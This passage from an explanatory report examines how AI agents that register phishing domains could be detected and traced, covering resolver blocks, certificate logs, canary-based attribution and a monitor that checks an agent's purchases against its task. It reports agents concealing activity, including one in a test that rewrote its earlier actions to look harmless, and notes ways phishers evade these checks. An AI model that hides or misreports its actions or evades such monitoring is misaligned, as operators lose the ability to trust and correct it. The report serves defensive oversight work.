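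When the evidence is weak, the response should be easy to undo. If only 8% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier calculation, a resolver could block the flagged domains for a few hours while an analyst checks them, and the registrar could then suspend any that are phishing. This also fits ICANN's contracts, which don't require registrars to act until they have evidence of abuse.

Foremski and Vixie recommend blocking every newly observed domain for a few hours, a few days or even a week. This requires no prior warning about the domain and also works on one that has been idle for a year. If the first victim's click is the first observed lookup, a 24-hour block would outlast the average campaign, which lasts 21 hours.

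However, most of the blocked domains will be harmless. In the 2018 data, 90.7% of new domains were neither blocklisted nor removed in their first week. A company might accept this on its own network, where employees who need a new site can ask for an exception. The operator of a public resolver with millions of users would have a harder time justifying it.

A phisher can also look up the domain early to start the block period, then wait for the block to expire. An agent could easily schedule that delay, but the delay would give CT monitors and registrars another week to find the domain.

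## Can a warning be tied to one agent's accounts?

Public records are seldom enough to trace a suspicious domain to the account that ordered it, and then to the operator and agent behind that account. They list the domain's name, dates, registrar and servers, but not whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. A DNS resolver can block a phishing domain such as tarnwickbank-login.com without knowing who bought it, but stopping the same buyer's next domain requires tracing the first one to its source.

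The companies that served the agent know more, but each holds a different part of the evidence. No published work appears to describe a working or tested system that combines those parts for domains bought by agents. Most of this section therefore describes how one could work, with invented numbers where nobody has measured the real ones.

### Who can link a domain to an agent?

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for something an agent did. According to the paper, the victim sees the harm but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the agent's language model has logs for each account but can't tell which session caused the harm.

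One example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The link emerged only after OpenAI noticed odd activity in one of its own tests and the two investigations were connected.

Buying a domain spreads the evidence across more companies:

| Who | Account-side record | What is usually missing |
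|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its instructions, the agent's reports, its own bills | Accounts the agent opened without telling it |
| Agent platform or model company | Model inputs and outputs, with times and the customer's account | What happened outside the model |
| Payment company | The payer's identity, the amount and the seller | What the domain is for |
| Registrar | The order, the customer's details, API calls and other domains in the account | The agent's instructions |
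| DNS host | Each DNS change and the login or token that made it | The buyer, if another company sold the domain |
| Certificate authority | The requesting account, the names it asked for and its IP addresses | Often the legal identity |
| Outside researcher | None | Everything above |

One company can appear in several of these rows. Under the protocol that Cloudflare designed with Stripe, Cloudflare can be the registrar, DNS host and web host, while Stripe vouches for the operator's identity.

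Even so, neither company can always tell that an agent made the purchase. Stripe offers its tool to both developers and their agents, and both type the same commands. The operator also owns the accounts that hold the services. If an operator lets three agents share one login, the records might prove that the account bought tarnwickbank-login.com without showing which agent did it, or whether the operator did it by hand. The agents in AISI's test that reused another agent's accounts would have caused the same confusion.

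A registrar could avoid some of this by giving each agent its own credentials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a broader version called identity binding, which involves checking a person's or company's identity and then linking it to a particular agent or its actions. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found such schemes too new to judge whether they would work at scale.

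### What the certificate authority knows

ACME, the usual protocol for automated certificate requests, gives each applicant an account at the CA. *RFC 8555* (Barnes et al., 2019) specifies that the account contains a status, a list of orders and any contact addresses the applicant chooses to give. Each order lists the domain names requested. A CA can also require the applicant to link the ACME account to an existing customer account, which might include billing details.

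The CT log receives none of this. The IETF's *RFC 9162*, the standard for an experimental second version of CT, specifies that a CA submits the certificate or precertificate, its type, and the chain of certificates needed to verify it. The log adds a timestamp and a hash of the CA's key. The format allows extensions, but the standard defines none and has no field for the requesting account. The logs described earlier follow the first version, and their entries don't identify the buyer either.

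Suppose a phisher uses one ACME account to get certificates for tarnwickbank-login.com and, two months later, payee-verify-centre.com. The CA can find both orders under that account, even if the phisher used different registrars and servers. Tarnwick Bank can see only the log, where the two entries appear unrelated.

The CA may still be unable to name the phisher. Let's Encrypt's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, says the CA keeps applicants' IP addresses, full request logs and details of their software for at least two years. But its *Law Enforcement Request Guidelines* explain that, because the service is free, the CA doesn't collect legal identities or payment details. If a hosting company requests certificates for its customers, the ACME account may also belong to the host and cover thousands of unrelated sites.

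An investigator can't get these records quickly. Let's Encrypt requires a subpoena for basic records and may require a court order for others, and police outside the United States generally have to go through a treaty process. Let's Encrypt can preserve the records for 90 days in the meantime. The records help an investigation after the attack, but they arrive far too late to stop a phisher who sends the link the same afternoon.

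A new way of proving control of a domain could make some of these accounts visible. *DNS-PERSIST-01* (Frank, 2026) describes a permanent DNS record that identifies both the CA and the applicant's ACME account. If the phisher used this method with one account for both domains, anyone who looked up the two records would see the same account address. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026) lists this as a privacy risk, because outsiders could infer that the domains share an account and probably infrastructure.

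The draft standard also explains how to avoid the link. The CA can issue a different address for each domain, or the applicant can open separate accounts, which would be easy for an agent. A match would also mean little if a hosting company used one account for all its customers.

Let's Encrypt planned to launch the method in the second quarter of 2026, but unresolved details of the standard could delay it until the third, according to *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline*, a thread on its forum. A software developer who later replied to Yoni D's feature request, *ACME*, could find the method only in Let's Encrypt's test system.

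### Tracing an agent through its model

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect an agent's visible behaviour to the model company's logs. It uses a canary, a distinctive signal that an investigator puts where the agent will read it. Applied to an email from tarnwickbank-login.com, it could work like this:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, replies to the email and includes an unusual reference code.
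2. If an agent reads the reply, it passes the text to its language model, and the code enters the model company's logs.
3. The investigator sends the company the code and the short period in which the agent probably read it.
4. The company searches its logs for that period and finds the session and the customer's account.

A phisher could use software to rewrite incoming messages and remove odd codes. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use signals that depend on a message's meaning, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. Removing these signals also removes information the agent needs to respond properly. The researchers report near-perfect detection with plain codes when nobody tries to evade detection, and good results with meaning-based signals when somebody does.

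The method is less useful for early warning because the agent has to read something from the investigator. A fake login page that saves passwords to a database doesn't require an agent to read anything. If the domain already accepts mail, the investigator could email a canary to it before the attack, but this would only work if an agent reads the mailbox.

The investigator also has to guess which company hosts the model, or ask several. The matching account may belong to an agent platform with many customers, and the platform would then have to search its own records. The method doesn't work for agents whose language model runs on the operator's own machines, because no outside company has logs to search.

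Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary investigations can also trace an agent, but they argue that piecing together records from several organisations is too slow to repeat for every incident once agents are common.

### Comparing the task with the records

Tying a warning to an agent's accounts is easier for operators, because they know which agent they are running and usually which accounts it has. An operator could use a monitor to compare the agent's task with what the agent bought and built.

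In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing a way to tie a warning to one agent's accounts. They interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI to study how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They suggest searching CT logs and passive DNS for unexpected connections, and checking a system's reports to its operators against its actions.

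Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and say nobody has validated them against a real incident. They also rate the chances of spotting unexpected connections as low unless regulators provide access to private data. This seems inconsistent with their claim that independent monitors could do it with existing public methods. A monitor for domain purchases has an advantage because an operator can give it access to the accounts.

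Such a monitor could have five steps:

1. The operator writes down the task in a form that software can check: which brands the agent may use, how many domains it may buy, and whether it may send email. The operator also lists the agent's accounts.
2. The monitor collects orders, payments and DNS changes directly from the companies that hold them, using read-only access that the agent can't change.
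3. It searches CT logs, zone files and passive DNS for domains that resemble the ones it knows about or share unusual infrastructure with them.
4. It compares every new domain and DNS record with the task and with the agent's own report.
5. It asks a person about anything the task doesn't explain.

The records from other companies are useful because the agent doesn't write them. An agent may misremember what it did, leave out a mistake or lie. In AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it. An agent with access to a DNS account can delete a record there but can't remove the certificate from the CT log. The registrar's order history would probably also survive, unless the registrar lets customers erase it.

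These records show what the agent did but not why. If the order history contains a domain missing from the agent's report, the agent may have hidden it or just summarised badly.

The monitor also covers only the accounts on its list. If the agent opens an account at another registrar, the order won't appear in the monitor's records. Public feeds might reveal the new domain, but they can't show that it belongs to this agent unless something connects it to the known accounts, such as a shared private server. A payment from the operator's card would be another clue, but an agent with money or credentials from elsewhere could avoid leaving it.

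### A shop agent buys a bank's name

Suppose a bootmaker asks an agent to run her online shop at fenwoldboots.com and allows it to buy more domains if they contain "fenwold". Running a shop is an ordinary use of the tools, and one of Stripe's ready-made templates helps people research popular products and launch one.

Suppose an agent reports that it has bought some domains for the autumn sale. The registrar's records show ten domains bought within a minute, including tarnwickbank-login.com. The DNS host's records show that the agent set up mail for that domain and added a hostname for a login page. A certificate for it appears in a CT log.

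To estimate how likely it is that the account is building phishing sites, the monitor can use likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a signal is among accounts that build phishing sites than among other accounts. The calculation starts with odds and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Assume that one account in 10,000 builds phishing sites, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Assume ratios of 50 for a lookalike of an unrelated brand, 10 for a batch, and 5 for mail and login records:

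1/9,999 × 50 × 10 × 5 = 2,500/9,999

That equals a probability of 2,500 / (2,500 + 9,999), or about 20%. The purchases also don't match the task of selling boots. If that mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability rises to about 71%.

All these numbers are invented, and the result is almost certainly too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among honest accounts, for example, those with a lookalike domain would have to be no more likely than the rest to buy in batches. But an honest firm that buys lookalikes to protect a client often buys many at once, so the batch adds much less evidence once the monitor has counted the lookalike.

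The mismatch overlaps even more with the first signal. Nearly every domain that imitates an unrelated bank will be a mismatch for a boot shop's task, regardless of who bought it or why, so giving both signals full weight counts much of the same evidence twice.

The batch ratio also looks too high. Cheadle and colleagues found that phishing domains were only about 1.5 times as likely to be in a batch as new domains in general. They counted domains rather than accounts, but their data gives no reason to expect a ratio near 10. The next table compares the assumed ratios with lower ones. The 1.5 comes from their data, and the other reductions are guesses to allow for the overlap.

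| Evidence so far | Assumed ratio | Probability | Lower ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01% | – | 0.01% |
| Lookalike of an unrelated brand | 50 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| Batch | 10 | 4.8% | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Mail and login records | 5 | 20% | 3 | 2.2% |
| Mismatch with the task | 10 | 71% | 4 | 8% |

The same evidence gives an estimate of 71% or 8%, depending on how much the signals overlap. A registrar or agent platform could replace the guesses with data by comparing accounts it later closed for phishing with a random sample of its other accounts. It would count how often the full combination of signals occurred in each group, so it would not need to multiply figures for the individual signals. Rare combinations would require records from a very large number of accounts.

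A mismatch between an agent's stated task and the domains it buys is likely to be most useful as a warning when the operator is honest. A bootmaker, for example, has no reason to misstate the task, so a bank's name among her purchases is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. The agent may have started impersonating the bank, or somebody may have broken into her account. A criminal can avoid the mismatch by stating a task that fits the purchases, such as building a banking help site. Registrars would still need other evidence to catch criminals, for example buyers' details that match earlier malicious orders.

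### Innocent accounts that look guilty

Honest businesses sometimes buy domains containing other companies' names. The table applies the first set of ratios to four of them, and treats every brand that the operator doesn't own as unrelated:

| Honest purchase | Signals | Probability before checking the task | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency buys 40 lookalikes to protect Tarnwick Bank | Lookalike, batch | 4.8% | Confirmation from the bank |
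| A shop buys a domain named after a shoe brand it sells | Lookalike, mail and login | 2.4% | The shop's page and its supplier |
| A security firm prepares a phishing exercise for the bank's staff | Lookalike, batch, mail and login | 20% | Confirmation from the bank |
| A review site registers tarnwickbank-reviews.com | Lookalike | 0.5% | The finished page |

If the bootmaker registered variations on her own shop's name, none of these signals would appear except perhaps the batch, because she owns the brand. An agency that did the same for a client would look more suspicious. The monitor could add the client's brand to the approved list, but it should confirm this with the client rather than rely on the operator's word, since a phisher would also claim to work for Tarnwick Bank.

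The shoe shop is harder to judge. Customers log in and receive emails about their orders, so a login page and mail records are normal, but a shop selling counterfeits would have them too. The monitor might rule out a fake bank page and still be unable to tell whether the shop has permission to use the brand.

The phishing exercise is the hardest case because its technical records can be identical to those of a real attack. The firm imitates the bank's login page, and its agent may have chosen the most convincing domain name available. Only the bank's permission makes the exercise legitimate. The monitor needs to confirm that permission through a contact it found independently, not an address supplied by the operator.

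A task that matches the purchases should lower the probability of phishing, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a mismatch appears in 50% of phishing accounts and 5% of honest ones, which gives the assumed ratio of 10. A match then appears in 50% of phishing accounts and 95% of honest ones, a ratio of about 0.53. That would lower the security firm's probability from 20% to about 12%.

The review site has the lowest probability, but intervening by mistake could silence criticism of the bank. The site can reasonably use the bank's name to show which bank it reviews. If the page asks visitors for their bank password, that gives the operator or the monitor a much better reason to intervene than the domain name alone.

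### From a question to a freeze

The monitor's response should depend on how likely phishing is and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of phishing, H the harm that a response would prevent if the account is phishing, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (C + H). Suppose a response would prevent $2,000 of losses. Asking the operator might take $20 of her time, wrongly freezing the agent's purchases and DNS changes might cost $200, and wrongly closing the whole account might cost $8,000. These invented costs give thresholds of about 1%, 9% and 80%:

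| Probability of phishing | Response | Effect on an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Keep a record | None |
| 1–9% | Ask the operator about the purchase | She answers a message |
| 9–80% | Freeze purchases and DNS changes while a person checks | The shop stays open, but the agent can't change it |
| Over 80% | Close the account and preserve its records | The shop may go offline |

The monitor would freeze the boot shop's agent at an estimated probability of 71% but only question it at 8%. It would freeze the security firm's purchases at either 12% or 20%, unless the bank had already confirmed the exercise. Because these estimates are so uncertain, closing an account should probably also require direct evidence, such as a live copy of the bank's login page.

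The formula overstates the value of a question because it assumes that each response would prevent the full $2,000 loss. A question can prevent that loss if the agent has drifted and the bootmaker cancels the purchase. It helps much less against a criminal, who can lie and send the lure sooner. If the domain is already receiving visitors, a resolver could block it while the monitor waits for a reply.

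The question also has to reach a person. Many agents can read and answer their operator's email, so the agent that bought the domain might confirm its own purchase. A prompt in a separate app that the agent can't control would be safer.

A freeze can be fairly narrow. Cloudflare gives the agent a token to use its account, so revoking that token could stop the agent without taking down the website or affecting the operator's login. This works less well if several agents share the token, or if the agent also has the operator's password. Revoking the token wouldn't affect accounts at other companies.

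### Privacy and wrong freezes

The companies in the table of record holders could detect more phishing if they shared data, but the combined records would reveal a lot about honest customers. A task description might mention an unreleased product or a legal dispute. Payments and domain orders could identify the person behind an anonymous website. An operator that runs its own monitor can avoid most of this exposure by sharing only confirmed cases.

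*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for overseeing AI in finance, would let supervisors pool data from several firms. One of the two ways it mentions to protect confidentiality is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result to hide any one customer's contribution. Differential privacy would suit a count of suspicious purchases across all registrars, but by design it couldn't identify the account that bought tarnwickbank-login.com.

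Secure multiparty computation lets firms calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A registrar and a payment company could use it to learn whether accounts they have each flagged belong to the same customer. They would need a common way to identify that customer and would have to agree on what to do about a match. *The Agentic Regulator* doesn't propose this use, so applying it to registrars is an inference.

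Companies could also keep their records separate until they had a legal reason to combine them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that it should be possible to reliably trace an agent's action to a legal person, but only through due process. It warns that the trace could lead to a straw principal, a real person who lends their name to somebody else. Criminals can already get past systems that depend on a verified name, as the Russian-speaking group did when its fraudulent accounts passed identity checks.

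Due process protects operators from casual searches, but it takes time. A compromise might let a company act immediately on its own records but require a legal order before it reveals the customer's name. The registrar could then freeze the agent's purchases without telling Tarnwick Bank who the bootmaker is.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a court can't assess a person's negligence until somebody has tied the agent's action to that person. It compares this identification with banks' know-your-customer checks. The argument concerns harm caused by agents, but operators also need to know who is responsible when a mistaken freeze causes harm. If the bootmaker loses a week of sales, the bank that raised the alarm, the firm that calculated the probability and the company that revoked the token could each blame another.

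Nobody seems to have settled who would compensate the bootmaker for a mistaken freeze. Contracts could make the company that imposes a freeze responsible for reviewing it, and let that company recover its costs from anyone who sent a careless report. They could also make a freeze expire after a day unless a person examines the evidence and renews it. A company that has to pay for its mistakes would have a reason to ask the bootmaker first, though it might also hesitate when an account really is being used for phishing.
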